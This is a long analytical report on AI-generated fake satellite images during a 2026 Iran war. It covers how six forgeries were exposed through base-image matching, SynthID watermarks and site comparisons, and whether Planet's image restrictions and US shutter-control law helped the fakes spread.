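Ukrinform reports that after the July release, restrictions remained in place over much of the Middle East, including Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza. Researchers could now compare radar results for Isfahan with sharp images from the spring, but they still could not use Planet's public archive to check the results for the 2,154 buildings in Lebanon.

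## How the fake satellite images were made, spread and exposed

Investigators who were short of current images also had to deal with forged ones. At least six fake satellite pictures of the war circulated between 28 February and 9 April, and all six exaggerated Iran's success. Fact-checkers exposed some within hours and others after a week or more, usually by comparing them with older pictures of the same place or by finding the mark of Google's AI tools.

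### How forgers make them

A forger usually starts with a base image, a real satellite picture from Google Earth or Bing Maps, and has an AI tool add craters, burnt roofs, fire or smoke. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) describes these edits as trivial with current tools. The base image supplies convincing roads, shadows and rooflines, and anyone who looks up the location will find a real place.

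The method also leaves evidence, because image generators often redraw parts of a picture that the forger didn't mean to change. A building far from the supposed explosion may gain a storey or lose a wall. The generators may also preserve things that should have changed, such as cars that were parked there when the satellite took the original image.

The open-source analyst Brady Africk told AFP that some forgers paste the damage onto a base image by hand. Others have an AI model generate the whole scene. Africk said poor AI fakes tend to have odd angles, blurred details and features that don't exist at the real site.

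Forged satellite pictures are older than these tools. Russia faked some in 2014 after the downing of a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine, and others appeared during the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. AI has mainly reduced the skill and time a forger needs. It also makes exaggeration easy. Copeland's *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech* shows a fake picture of a huge explosion at an American base in Iraq, which somebody made from a real picture of a much smaller cloud of smoke.

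### Why viewers are poor judges

Few people know what a burnt radar dome should look like from above, so they are less likely to notice an error in a fake satellite image than a sixth finger on a hand. Symeon Papadopoulos, the media verification researcher, blamed this inexperience for people believing the fakes. Africk blamed misplaced trust in satellite images, which he called "photos just like any other".

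Overhead pictures also contain few clues to the location they show. A street scene may include shop signs, number plates or a famous building, but a military base seen from above is mostly roofs and tarmac. Viewers have to rely on the caption, so a picture of Bahrain can pass for one of Qatar.

Alexios Mantzarlis, a co-founder of the investigative outlet Indicator, said in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) that AI fakes mislead most when they appear among real material. Many people who might recognise a fake if they examined it scroll past and keep only an impression.

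### The radar in Qatar

The best-documented fake followed the IRGC's announcement on 28 February that it had "completely destroyed" an American missile-tracking radar in Qatar. The Tehran Times, a state-linked English-language newspaper, first relayed the claim on X without images, according to *Fake Image Of Destroyed Early Warning AN/FPS-132 Radar In Qatar* (Thompson, 2026). The newspaper later posted two satellite images of "an American radar in Qatar", supposedly taken before and after the strike.

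Both images show the US naval base in Manama, Bahrain. DW matched the "before" image to a Google Earth capture of 10 February 2025. The "after" image is an AI-altered version of that capture. BBC Verify found three vehicles in exactly the same spots in both, although the photos had supposedly been taken a year apart.

Schenk (2026), in *Inconsistencies In Before/After Image Showing Damage To US Base In Bahrain*, overlaid the before and after images, aligning them by the structures in the bottom left corner. Two extra structures had appeared on a nearly flat roof, and buildings at the top of the picture had changed shape and gained solar panels. An explosion could not have added the roof structures. Builders could have added them over several months, but the cars would have moved in that time.

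Google's software supported this conclusion. *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026) reports that "all or part" of the picture contained SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to images they make or edit.

The exact date of the post is uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1494* gives 28 February, while BBC Verify says the fake began to spread on 1 March. Schenk's screenshot of what appears to be the same pair on Facebook dates from 21:49 UTC on 28 February. That was 1:19 a.m. on 1 March in Tehran, so the two dates may refer to the same night. The Facebook post had no description. The Tehran Times may have picked up a picture already circulating, and nobody has publicly identified who made it.

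By late March the newspaper's post had more than 950,000 views. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports millions of views, a figure that probably includes copies in other languages and on other platforms.

Iran did strike the Bahrain base. BBC Verify confirmed several videos of drones and missiles hitting it on 28 February, and the New York Times published real images of the damage from Planet and Airbus. Summers notes that the white dome shown in the fake also appears damaged in real images. A reader who checked only whether Iran had hit that dome could have concluded the picture was genuine.

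But the fake had the wrong country, target and details of the damage. The target was the most important error, because Iran had damaged communications equipment in Bahrain, whereas the radar in Qatar was an early-warning system for ballistic missiles that the US Air Force had hired Raytheon to build for $1.06 billion. On 3 March Thompson could find no American or Qatari confirmation that Iran had hit the radar, and no new satellite image of the site.

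Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, told the Reuters Institute that state-aligned actors can use AI satellite pictures to "cosmetically validate official accounts", and gave this case as her example. The IRGC had offered no evidence for its announcement, and the picture seemed to provide it.

On 3 March an account on X posted another picture of the supposedly wrecked radar, with an Arabic caption that called it "just the beginning". Thompson compared the picture with the real site on Google Maps and with an artist's drawing from 2017. The fake had a single octagonal antenna array, whereas the real radar has three circular arrays on a much larger rectangular building, with paved roads and other buildings nearby.

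### Fires in Qatar

On 19 March an X user posted what looked like a satellite view of the Persian Gulf and wrote that Qatar's large oil fields were ablaze. The post had over 349,000 views within a few days, according to MEAWW's *Does a satellite image show burning oil fields in Qatar’s Persian Gulf?* (2026). The forger had left the visible logo of Gemini, Google's AI assistant, in the lower right corner. Another user commented "You are not even trying anymore" and posted an enlargement of the logo.

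The fire was also too large for the scale of the image. If a picture 1,000 pixels wide covers 500 kilometres of coast, each pixel is half a kilometre across, so smoke from a large fire would be visible but individual flames would not. DW thought the forger had probably added the fire to a real satellite image, partly because a reverse image search found several recent copies, though those copies show only that the picture had spread.

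As in Bahrain, there was a real attack behind the fake: Iranian missiles had hit Qatar's liquefied natural gas facilities.

Another picture of burning fuel sites in Qatar came from an X account posing as MizarVision, the Chinese company that labels satellite images. The account dated from January, before the war, used stolen logos and listed its location as "Chinatown, Portland". The real company publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, and in February it disowned every X account using its name.

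The fake account's picture was a heavily filtered black-and-white view of the Ras Laffan refinery under several plumes of smoke. DW noticed that all the explosions were at nearly the same stage, although real tanks hit at different moments would burn differently. This suggests that the forger made one plume and copied it. DW found the same layout of oil tanks, without the smoke, on Google Earth. DW gives no view count, but says the picture appeared many times across the internet.

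X removed the account, but the confusion over the name persisted. On 30 April the military magazine Unipath published *Chinese satellite imagery aiding Iranian attacks in Arabian Gulf* (2026), crediting two pictures to "X@MIZARVISION". The pictures may well be genuine, but the company says it has no account on X, so the credit cannot establish where they came from.

### Invented scenes

An AI-generated picture of a strike on painted aircraft spread widely despite its crude details. It shows an airfield from above, with two jet silhouettes and a crater where a third should be. Only paint on the ground remains of the third, so the bomb seems to have hit a decoy. Manojlović (2026), in *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI*, traced a copy on Telegram to 5 March. A Facebook post the next day drew more than 224,000 reactions and 12,000 shares (Islam, *Image claiming U.S.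 struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*). In the caption, the poster also claimed that Iran had used the trick at more than a hundred airbases.

The story was plausible at the time. On 4 March the Israeli military had released a video that it said showed a strike on an Iranian helicopter, and some viewers suspected the helicopter was a decoy. Iran had used decoys in its war with Iraq in the 1980s. But Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found no Iranian official who had confirmed the tactic, although some captions said Iran had confirmed it.

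Tal Hagin, the information warfare analyst, pointed out that the coordinates printed on the picture were gibberish. AFP's fact-checkers noticed that the silhouettes were identical and too big for the buildings beside them, and that neat circles surrounded an unusually symmetrical crater. Islam found a SynthID watermark, and Google's tool marked the whole picture as AI-made, so the forger probably didn't start from a photograph of a real airfield.

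A fake image of a destroyed US base in Kuwait appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads on 8 and 9 April. It shows burning buildings in a desert, with the caption "Latest Status of the US Base in Kuwait." Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* calls it widely shared but gives no figures. Two days before the image appeared, CBS News had reported that an Iranian attack on Ali Al Salem Air Base had injured 15 Americans, so many readers would have expected such a picture.

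The caption did not identify the base, so Full Fact ruled out several. Ali Al Salem is far larger than the site in the picture, and its buildings are arranged differently. The layout in the picture did not match Ahmad al-Jaber Air Base, Camp Arifjan, Camp Buehring or the port at Shuaiba either. Full Fact concluded that AI had probably generated the whole picture, because it contained a SynthID watermark and matched no real place.

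### Imposter OSINT accounts

People were posing as open-source investigators before AI-generated satellite images were common. Space Daily's *Digital 'sleuths' fuel misinformation after Iran strikes* describes how self-proclaimed digital investigators passed off a months-old video as footage of the drones Iran used in its April 2024 drone and missile attack on Israel.

In 2026 such accounts could also fabricate satellite images. A before-and-after layout, printed coordinates or a company's watermark makes a picture look like an analyst's work. These details can also expose a forgery, because anyone can look up the coordinates on a map or check where the company publishes its images.

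An account's name can also make fake posts look authoritative. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the company had found a man in Pakistan running 31 hacked accounts that posted AI-generated war videos. The man had renamed the accounts "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February, the day before the war began, according to The Times of Israel's *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant*.

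ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, identified two larger groups on X, with 41 accounts between them, in *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026). Most posed as news outlets, military bodies or commentators rather than OSINT analysts, and the study does not single out satellite images. But the accounts built credibility in much the same way, by buying blue check marks, changing their names and reposting one another. One had changed its name 69 times since 2021. Together, the two groups had more than 1.1 billion views in the first month of the war. ISD found no firm evidence that a state ran either group and could not tell whether they wanted money or influence.

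X pays some users based on engagement with their posts. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, called viral AI content "basically a money printer" and estimated that X pays $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. At that rate, a post with 950,000 views would earn at most about $11, and the two networks ISD described would earn at most about $14,000 from all their views. Someone who runs dozens of automated accounts might find that worthwhile, but it is a weak motive for making any one picture. In early March, X said it would temporarily stop paying users who posted unlabeled AI videos of armed conflict.

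### What each check can show

No single check exposed all six fakes.

| Fake | Matching real image | Google AI mark | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar "in Qatar", by 1 March | Bahrain, 10 February 2025 | SynthID | Same vehicles, extra structures |
| Second radar picture, 3 March | None | None reported | Wrong antennas and building |
| Painted aircraft, 5 March | None | SynthID | Nonsense coordinates, identical jets |
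| Burning oil fields, 19 March | None identified | Visible Gemini logo | Fire wrong for the scale |
| Ras Laffan, by 29 March | Google Earth, date not given | None reported | Repeated plumes |
| US base in Kuwait, 8 April | None | SynthID | Layout matches no known base |

A matching base image is the strongest evidence that somebody altered a picture, because anyone can repeat the comparison, but it doesn't show what really happened at the site. It also requires finding the original, and search engines are unreliable for this. *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving* (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2026) describes a study of Google's reverse image search in which less than 30% of the results for viral manipulated media debunked it. Many of the others repeated the false claim.

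When there is no original image, a checker can compare the picture with the place it supposedly shows. This worked for the second radar because the site is unique and visible on public maps. The comparison took longer for Kuwait, and it would be nearly impossible if the caption said only "a base in the Gulf".

SynthID is quick to check, and Google opened the image check to everyone in the Gemini app in November 2025 (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). The watermark shows that Google's AI made or edited a picture, but Full Fact points out that the watermark alone does not reveal which. Someone who used Gemini to sharpen a genuine photograph of a bombed base could therefore add a watermark to real evidence.

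A missing watermark is weak evidence that an image is real, because heavy compression, filters or editing can hide the watermark. Some internet users also offer tools that they say remove it. EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification network of European public broadcasters, found that SynthID's detector missed a Google AI image in a photograph of a screen. A watermark might not survive in an image like the filtered black-and-white picture of Ras Laffan.

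The forger may also have used another company's software. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced on 19 May that the company would start putting SynthID into its images, so an OpenAI image from March or April would not have had that watermark. OpenAI's public checker still covers only OpenAI's output, and Meta has its own watermark and checker. Reuters found in July that Meta's checker missed some of the company's own AI images after they were cropped.

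Detection software such as Hive and ImageWhisperer checks for patterns typical of AI images and gives a score, without needing a watermark. Hive rated the image of the painted aircraft 99.8% likely to be AI-made, which agreed with the watermark. ImageWhisperer gave the image of the burning oil fields only 73%, and DW warned that such tools sometimes flag real pictures.

False positives matter because most pictures a newsroom checks may be real. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine images. If 50 of 1,000 pictures are fake, the detector will flag 45 fakes and about 48 genuine ones, so a flagged picture is slightly more likely to be real than fake. A flag is a reason to look for an original or a location, but it is not enough to call a picture a forgery.

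Judging images by eye has the same weakness. AFP's fact-checkers treated the sharpness and vivid contrast of the painted aircraft picture as signs that it was fake, but a good commercial satellite image can be sharp too. Mahsa Alimardani, who works on AI and evidence at the human rights group WITNESS, told the Reuters Institute that opposition media and diaspora accounts had dismissed verified images of casualties from Minab as AI-generated, for reasons including "the lighting is too good". She calls this the liar's dividend, meaning that once people know fakes exist, anyone can use that knowledge to deny real evidence.

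Technical tools can make such a denial look scientific. On 9 March an X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute accused the New York Times of publishing a fabricated photograph of a crowd in Tehran. Part of its evidence was error level analysis, which resaves a JPEG and looks for areas that lose detail differently from the rest, a possible sign of editing. But the account had run at least some of its tests on a screenshot of an Instagram post. Instagram had already compressed the photograph, and the screenshot added the app's buttons and text, so the results were useless. The first post in the thread had more than 600,000 views before the account deleted its accusations.

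Many X users asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to verify images and videos. For hours, Grok misidentified a real image of the Minab school attack as an old one, according to EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*, and BBC Verify found that it had wrongly identified an AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv as real. Silverman and Mantzarlis cite research on four earlier events in which Grok became more likely to answer correctly as fact-checkers published more articles. It was therefore least reliable in the first hours, before anyone had checked the claims.

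## Did missing images help the fakes

Critics who blamed the restrictions for the forged satellite pictures could mean that forgers made more of them, that fact-checkers took longer to expose them, or that more people believed them. The dates count against the idea that forgers made more. The delays may have slowed the exposure of subtle forgeries, but fact-checkers did not need new images to refute the known ones. Almost nobody has measured how many people believed the forgeries.

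### A fake older than the delays

Critics most often cite the fake Tehran Times picture of a wrecked American radar "in Qatar". The picture was circulating by 1 March, five days before Planet first delayed its images and eight days before it imposed a two-week delay. Hvylya, summarising The Economist, nevertheless writes that the fake emerged in a "near-perfect environment for disinformation" because Planet had imposed a two-week blackout.

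The AI Incident Database's date of 28 February may be that of the IRGC's claim rather than the forgery. Either way, Summers had exposed the forgery by 3 March, so Planet's delays cannot have caused it or slowed its first exposure. At most, they helped it keep spreading afterwards.

Two more of the six known satellite fakes also appeared before the first delay.

| Fake | First known date | Planet's rule at the time | What a new image could have added |
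|---|---|---|---|
| Radar "in Qatar" | By 1 March | None | The real condition of the radar |
| Second radar picture | 3 March | None | The same |
| Painted aircraft | 5 March | None | Nothing, because the location is unknown |
| Burning oil fields | 19 March | 14-day delay | Little, because free images show fires that large |
| Ras Laffan | By 29 March | Probably 14-day delay | Which tanks had really burned |
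| US base in Kuwait | 8 April | Indefinite withhold | The real damage at the base Iran had attacked |

Fact-checkers exposed all six fakes using older images, public maps, Google's marks on AI-generated images, or errors in the pictures. The restrictions therefore did not keep any of these fakes from being exposed.

### Whether forgers made more

Three of the fakes appeared in the six days before the first delay, and three in the 35 days from 6 March to 9 April. The rate therefore fell, when it should have risen if missing images had encouraged forgers. Six cases are too few to prove much, especially as fact-checkers chose which fakes to write about and public interest was probably highest at the start of the war.

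Broader evidence also points to an early surge in fakes, before Planet had delayed any images. EBU Spotlight reported that on 4 March Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify said the war might already have set a record for viral AI-generated videos and images. Cyabra, which sells analysis of online disinformation, says a pro-Iran campaign published 1,053 posts at 07:00 UTC the next day and 1,191 more at 11:00. The campaign's accounts shared the same AI videos with nearly identical captions.

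AI-generated scenes of a ruined Tel Aviv and downed F-35 jets also flooded social media during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, soon after Iran retaliated, according to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO). One of the first to go viral came from the Tehran Times' X account. A study reported by The Jerusalem Post found that 90% of the AI-generated fakes from that war served Iran's side, mostly by exaggerating military power. The fakes of 2026 did the same, so forgers already had the method and the motive nine months before Planet's restrictions.

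The restrictions might still have encouraged some forgers, since a person making a fake in late March could have read that Planet was withholding images and felt safer. But no forger has said so publicly, and the one who left the Gemini logo on the fake of the burning oil fields does not seem to have worried about getting caught.

### How many fakes a satellite could have checked

The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war in its first two weeks, according to The Decoder. Together they reached millions of people. This is the best-known count of the war's fakes, but it cannot show whether the delays made a difference because it combines six days without restrictions and eight days with them.

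The published total also isn't broken down by subject, so nobody can say exactly how many of the 110 a satellite image could have checked. A list in a CNN article gives a rough idea. Dale (2026), in *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops*, describes 11 fakes from roughly the same period. Five show damage at a place a satellite could photograph:

- a missile barrage on Tel Aviv
- an attack on an airport there
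- a burning American base in Iraq
- a fire at the US embassy in Saudi Arabia
- the forged satellite picture of the Bahrain base

The other six include scenes of captured American soldiers, mourning Iranians and the body of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, under rubble. A satellite image could do little to test those. If the New York Times collection had the same mix, satellite images could have helped check about 50 of the 110. But Dale picked striking examples rather than a representative sample, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

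Even those 50 would not all have needed a satellite image. Many people in Tel Aviv could see for themselves whether the skyline was on fire. Planet's daily images mainly cover land, so they would have been little help in checking the fakes that showed the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln in flames. Prompt satellite images matter most for places that few people can photograph from the ground, such as military bases. Only one of Dale's 11 fakes was itself a satellite image.

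Full Fact found that much of the war's misinformation was old footage with a new caption rather than AI-generated pictures. In one example, people shared footage of a 2015 warehouse fire in China as an explosion in Tel Aviv. A fact-checker can expose such a clip by finding the original.

### Whether fact-checkers took longer

Existing evidence was enough to refute all six known forgeries, but that is limited reassurance because fact-checkers mostly publish cases they can settle. A careful forgery of one burnt hangar, made from an image of the right base and with no watermark, might take a new image to refute. Without one, a fact-checker might not publish a finding, and the forgery would never appear in a list of known fakes.

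The best evidence on such hidden forgeries comes from the Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Its reporters set aside 19 of the 128 Iranian images (15%) as inconclusive. Newer Planet images might have settled those cases. Without sharp images, a fake among the 19 could have gone undetected, though there is no particular reason to think any of them was fake.

Free images limit that room because forgers tend to exaggerate. A burnt patch 100 metres across covers about 80 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, so a fact-checker can see whether it exists, though small holes don't show up. The restrictions would therefore have made false claims of small damage harder to disprove than false claims of large damage, yet the fakes that spread showed whole bases in ruins or oil fields in flames.

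Manisha Ganguly of the Guardian told the Reuters Institute that the new limits had "significantly delayed" verification. She was describing all the work of establishing what had happened, including but not limited to exposing fakes. In the same article, Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch said that fakes slow investigators down because they have more false material to sort through. A newsroom that took longer to check pictures in March may have lacked satellite images, enough staff to handle the number of fakes, or both.

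Access to images does not guarantee fast verification either. Associated Press' *Satellite photos suggest Iran attack on Qatar air base hit geodesic dome* (2025) appeared on 11 July and relied on a Planet image taken 16 days earlier, on 25 June. That gap is slightly longer than the delay Planet imposed the following March. Somebody had to look at the relevant part of the right base before the image was useful.

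Some verification tools also failed for reasons unrelated to Planet. A study by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that Google's reverse image search had produced inaccurate AI summaries of fabricated pictures from the war, according to an AFP report carried by GPS Daily. A user who searched for a fake could get a summary that presented it as real.

### False pictures of real attacks

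Exposing a forgery shows only that a particular picture is false. If Iran did attack the place in the picture, people still want to know how bad the damage was, and often only a current image can show that.

The Kuwait fake is the clearest case, because it followed a real attack on Ali Al Salem Air Base. Full Fact could show the picture was false, but not what the base looked like after the attack, because Planet was by then withholding images indefinitely. The Washington Post's survey, which found damage to Patriot missile defence equipment at the base, did not come out until 6 May, so for most of a month readers who knew the picture was fake had no good public picture to replace it.

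By contrast, Full Fact could cite satellite evidence when it checked an earlier fake, a picture of parents leaning over body bags at a funeral for the children killed in Minab. The British MP Zarah Sultana was among those who shared it. Full Fact called the picture fake but added that analysis of satellite images showed several strikes and burn marks around the school. That made it harder to dismiss the attack because the picture was fake.

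The radar in Qatar is a harder case because Iran did damage it, although fact-checkers were right that both pictures of it were forged. On 4 March, Massa (2026) wrote in *Iran strikes US radar and communication systems in the Gulf* that the radar appeared to have been hit, but noted inconsistencies in the satellite images then circulating online. On 11 April, The Aviationist (2026) reported on ground photographs published by Al Jazeera that showed damage to the radar.

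A reader who saw only the debunking in early March could easily have concluded that the radar was untouched, although Thompson had said only that the strike was unconfirmed. The Aviationist dates the strike to March, but the IRGC announced the radar's destruction on 28 February. Either the article's date is imprecise, or Iran hit the radar after claiming to have destroyed it. Daily images starting at the end of February might have shown which.

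Those images might still not have shown the full damage. The Aviationist found that the damage looked more extensive in the ground photographs than in satellite pictures, perhaps because a radar's antennas face sideways and a satellite captures mostly the roof. An analyst also had to know where to look. Several reports place the radar at al-Udeid, but the coordinates Thompson gives are about 65 kilometres north of the air base, so a single high-resolution image of al-Udeid would not have shown it.

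This is the strongest version of the critics' argument. The restrictions did not stop anyone from exposing the Kuwait fake, but they left open what had actually happened, and people may keep believing a false account if nothing accurate is available to replace it.

### Whether more people believed the fakes

View counts do not measure belief. Some of the 950,000 views of the Tehran Times post came from people who scrolled past it, laughed at it or were checking whether it was real. To show that the restrictions made people more likely to believe fakes, a researcher would have to compare how many people believed a fake when real images were available and when they were not.

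Recent experiments show that people are bad at spotting AI-generated images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted pictures into real and AI-made, 20 at a time. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and improved little with repeated attempts. The pictures were deliberately difficult, and most people spent about seven seconds on each.

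For *SynCred-Bench* (2026), 20 university students judged 100 AI-generated images and 100 others, with five students judging each image. They caught 60.2% of the AI images but wrongly flagged 35.8% of the others. With a majority vote, they caught 63% and wrongly flagged 27%. If 50 of 1,000 war pictures were fake, people with the students' individual error rates would flag about 30 of the fakes and 340 genuine pictures.

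Training people to spot AI-made images may help, but it can also make them more suspicious of real ones. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested a 30-minute course with intelligence analysts and found that they became better at telling real images from AI-made ones. It also describes an earlier experiment in which training helped people catch more fakes but led them to mistake more real images for fakes.

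None of these experiments asked people to judge satellite images. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) used about 134,000 real and synthetic ones, but to train detection software. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) uses mock social media posts, including one about the radar strike, attributed to the Tehran Times, and one about the dead schoolchildren. It examines whether crediting the use of AI affects people's trust in a post, not whether seeing a real image would have made them believe the radar claim less. These experiments also do not test how well a correction works after four days or two weeks, which is what matters for judging Planet's delays.

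There is plenty of evidence that people doubted real pictures, but little that missing satellite images were the reason. Social media users wrongly dismissed a genuine photograph of graves being dug in Minab as fake. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, matched it to the town's cemetery using Google Maps, so the check did not need a new satellite image. EDMO reports that in June 2025 people claimed a real photograph of a body in rubble in Tehran came from Syria. Doubts of this kind start with a viewer's suspicion, and satellite images are not detailed enough to show a face.

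Whether people believe a picture also depends on who publishes it. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, describe how AI-generated pictures reached international newsrooms, including their own at DW, through a photo agency called SalamPix. Editors trusted the agency, and more satellite images would not have corrected that mistake unless someone had already thought to check.

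### Other causes

Governments in the region were hiding far more than Planet was. Iran cut the internet during mass protests on 8 January, seven weeks before the war, according to GIJN's *How BBC Experts Confirmed Hundreds Killed in Iran's Protest Crackdown*. During the June 2025 war, by contrast, Iranians reported strikes widely on social media until the authorities began restricting access in its second week, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told NPR in Michigan Public's *How governments have tried to hide information about the Iran war online* (2026).

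The blackout in Iran probably does little to explain the known satellite fakes, because five of the six supposedly show places in Gulf states. Gulf censorship is a better explanation. Authorities there had arrested hundreds of people over pictures or "misleading" posts, and few residents can see inside an American base. Jim Krane, an energy researcher at Rice University, told NPR that the Gulf states were also protecting their reputation as safe places to live and invest. With little footage from the ground, satellite images became more important, so Planet's restrictions and Gulf censorship made each other's effects worse.

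Cheap AI tools explain the number of fakes more directly than missing images do. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that ten years ago there might have been "one or two fake things" in such a conflict, compared with hundreds now. The supply of fakes did not depend on how much of Planet's archive was open. In late July, after Planet had reopened much of it, Google paused its own AI satellite images. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that journalists, human rights advocates and open-source analysts had objected to them. The article's illustration was an AI-generated view of fires on and around Kharg Island.

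Data from X also suggest that the increase began before the war. X users can propose corrections to posts, called Community Notes. Brookings, a Washington research institute, counted more than 5,000 notes that mentioned AI after the war began, the most in any period since AI image tools became widely available. But the number had already jumped after a terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia and violence linked to immigration enforcement in Minnesota, two places where Planet had not restricted images.

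About 7% to 8% of all notes referred to AI in the period Brookings examined, up from 1.5% around the 2024 US election. These figures are only a rough guide to the number of fakes, because the search terms included "bot" and "bots", which people also use for automated accounts, and some note writers may have mistaken real pictures for fakes. Over the same period, the share of notes that users rated helpful fell. With more posts under suspicion and a smaller share of corrections reaching readers, fakes would take longer to expose even if every satellite image were available.

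X's payments for popular posts gave some users a reason to publish fakes. In March, X began suspending users from the payment programme for 90 days if they posted AI war videos without labelling them. But most X users are not in the programme, and Brookings notes that enforcement relied partly on metadata that anyone can remove.

The earlier war, the surge before 6 March and the trend on X all suggest that AI tools and online incentives were the main causes of the fakes. Planet's restrictions more plausibly made some questions about damage harder to answer once fakes were circulating.

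### What researchers could still measure

The New York Times list would be a good start if it gave the date each fake first appeared, the place it showed and when somebody first exposed it. Researchers could then separate the fakes that couldn't be exposed without a new satellite image from those that could, and see whether only the first group took longer to expose after 6 March.

A comparison with another war would help rule out other causes. Suppose the typical time to expose a satellite fake rose from two days to five in the Middle East, and from two to three in Ukraine, where Planet had not changed its policy. If both times would otherwise have risen by the same amount, the restrictions added about two days. Public Community Notes data could supply many of the dates, but someone would have to read the notes instead of counting keywords.

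The July reopening, which SatNews reported on 5 July, could also let researchers compare how quickly people exposed fakes of Iran's 17 July attack on Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan and of the April attack in Kuwait. They would first have to confirm that Planet's images of the Jordanian base were publicly available. Where the reopened archive covers the right places and dates, the Washington Post could also recheck the 19 Iranian pictures it set aside. If several proved to be forged, the case that missing images helped fakes go undetected would be much stronger.

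It would take an experiment to find out whether the missing images made people more likely to believe the fakes. Researchers could show volunteers a forged satellite picture and correct it the same day, after four days or after two weeks. Half of each group would also see a genuine image of the site. A week after their correction, all the volunteers would be asked what they thought had happened there and whether they trusted other real pictures from the war. Comparing their answers would show how much the delay and the missing image each mattered.

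## Who decided: the company, its largest customer or the law

Planet said that it decided on its own to delay images in March, and that it withheld them in April in response to a government request. The US government has the legal power to order such restrictions but did not use it. The dispute is therefore about how free Planet was to refuse, which depends on what officials could have done if it had refused and on how much of its income comes from governments.

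### The licence an American operator needs

Since 1992, when Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act, American companies have needed a government licence to photograph the Earth from orbit. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences. The U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* requires each holder to operate its satellites so as "to preserve the national security of the United States".

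A company that breaks its licence faces a fine of up to $10,000 a day. If Planet had defied an order from 4 April to 4 July, the maximum fine for one licence would have been about $910,000, roughly 1% of its quarterly revenue. The department can also ask a federal court to suspend a licence and stop a company's operations at once, which is a greater danger to the company than the fine.

A company that refused a voluntary request would probably not breach its licence. The current regulations, in the eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), tie the duty to preserve national security to the licence's other conditions, so the duty does not oblige a company to do whatever officials ask. But the Act also lets the department go to court over a failure to comply with "national security concerns", a phrase vague enough to worry a company's lawyers.

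The law requires a licence holder to offer any foreign government, on request, the images it has of that government's own territory, without delay and on reasonable terms, unless another law or licence condition forbids it. Newspapers have no such right. Kuwait could therefore have asked Planet for new pictures of Kuwait in March. Sanctions would presumably have ruled out a similar request from Iran for pictures of its own territory.

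Israel is the only country with its own permanent limit on American commercial satellite images. Since 1996, US law has barred American companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. *When Washington Closes the Shutter* (Kruczek, 2026) explains that this kept images of Israel at a resolution of 2 metres until 2020, when NOAA accepted that 12 companies in eight countries were already selling sharper ones and lowered the limit to 40 centimetres. Planet's Pelican satellites have the same resolution. The rule limits only detail, so it did not require Planet to withhold recent images of Israel in April.

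### How an order would work

The regulations call an order to stop collecting or releasing images a "limited-operations directive". Shutter control is the informal name. Issuing one takes three steps:

1. The defense secretary decides that national security requires limits, or the secretary of state decides that foreign policy or an international obligation does. Neither may delegate the decision.
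2. That secretary sends the commerce secretary the conditions to impose and describes the interest at risk. The departments consult first unless the matter is too urgent.
3. The Commerce Department immediately notifies the companies. If the commerce secretary objects, the order takes effect anyway while the White House tries to settle the disagreement.

Officials should impose limits only "for the smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". They should also consider milder measures than a ban, such as delaying images or reducing their quality. The wording on area and time comes from a 2017 memorandum between government departments, which the 2020 rules reproduce as an appendix, although CJR presents it as an assurance in the rules themselves. The memorandum creates no legal rights, so a company could not use it to sue over an order that seemed too broad.

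Planet's 96-hour delay resembles the milder measures in the memorandum, which requires an order to cover as small an area and last as short a time as possible. The indefinite withholding of images would have been much harder to justify by that standard, because it covered most of the Middle East, including Gaza and Lebanon, and was to last until the conflict ended. But the standard applies only to orders, and the government made a request, so it did not have to show that the standard was met.

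### Which satellites an order can reach

In 2020 the Commerce Department exempted many satellites from shutter control altogether. The rules sort each satellite system into one of three tiers, according to who else sells similar images:

| Tier | Who else offers substantially the same images | Must obey shutter control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources outside US licensing, such as foreign companies | No |
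| 2 | Only other US-licensed companies | Yes |
| 3 | Nobody | Yes, and temporary extra conditions may apply |

The reasoning behind the exemption resembles the critics' argument against Planet's restrictions. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), which introduced the rules, points out that foreign satellites could keep taking the same pictures even if every American company obeyed an order. When Congress passed the Act in 1992, no private imaging satellites existed. By 2020 more than 40 other countries had imaging systems, and the department concluded that the government would have to adapt its operations to being watched, however it regulated American companies.

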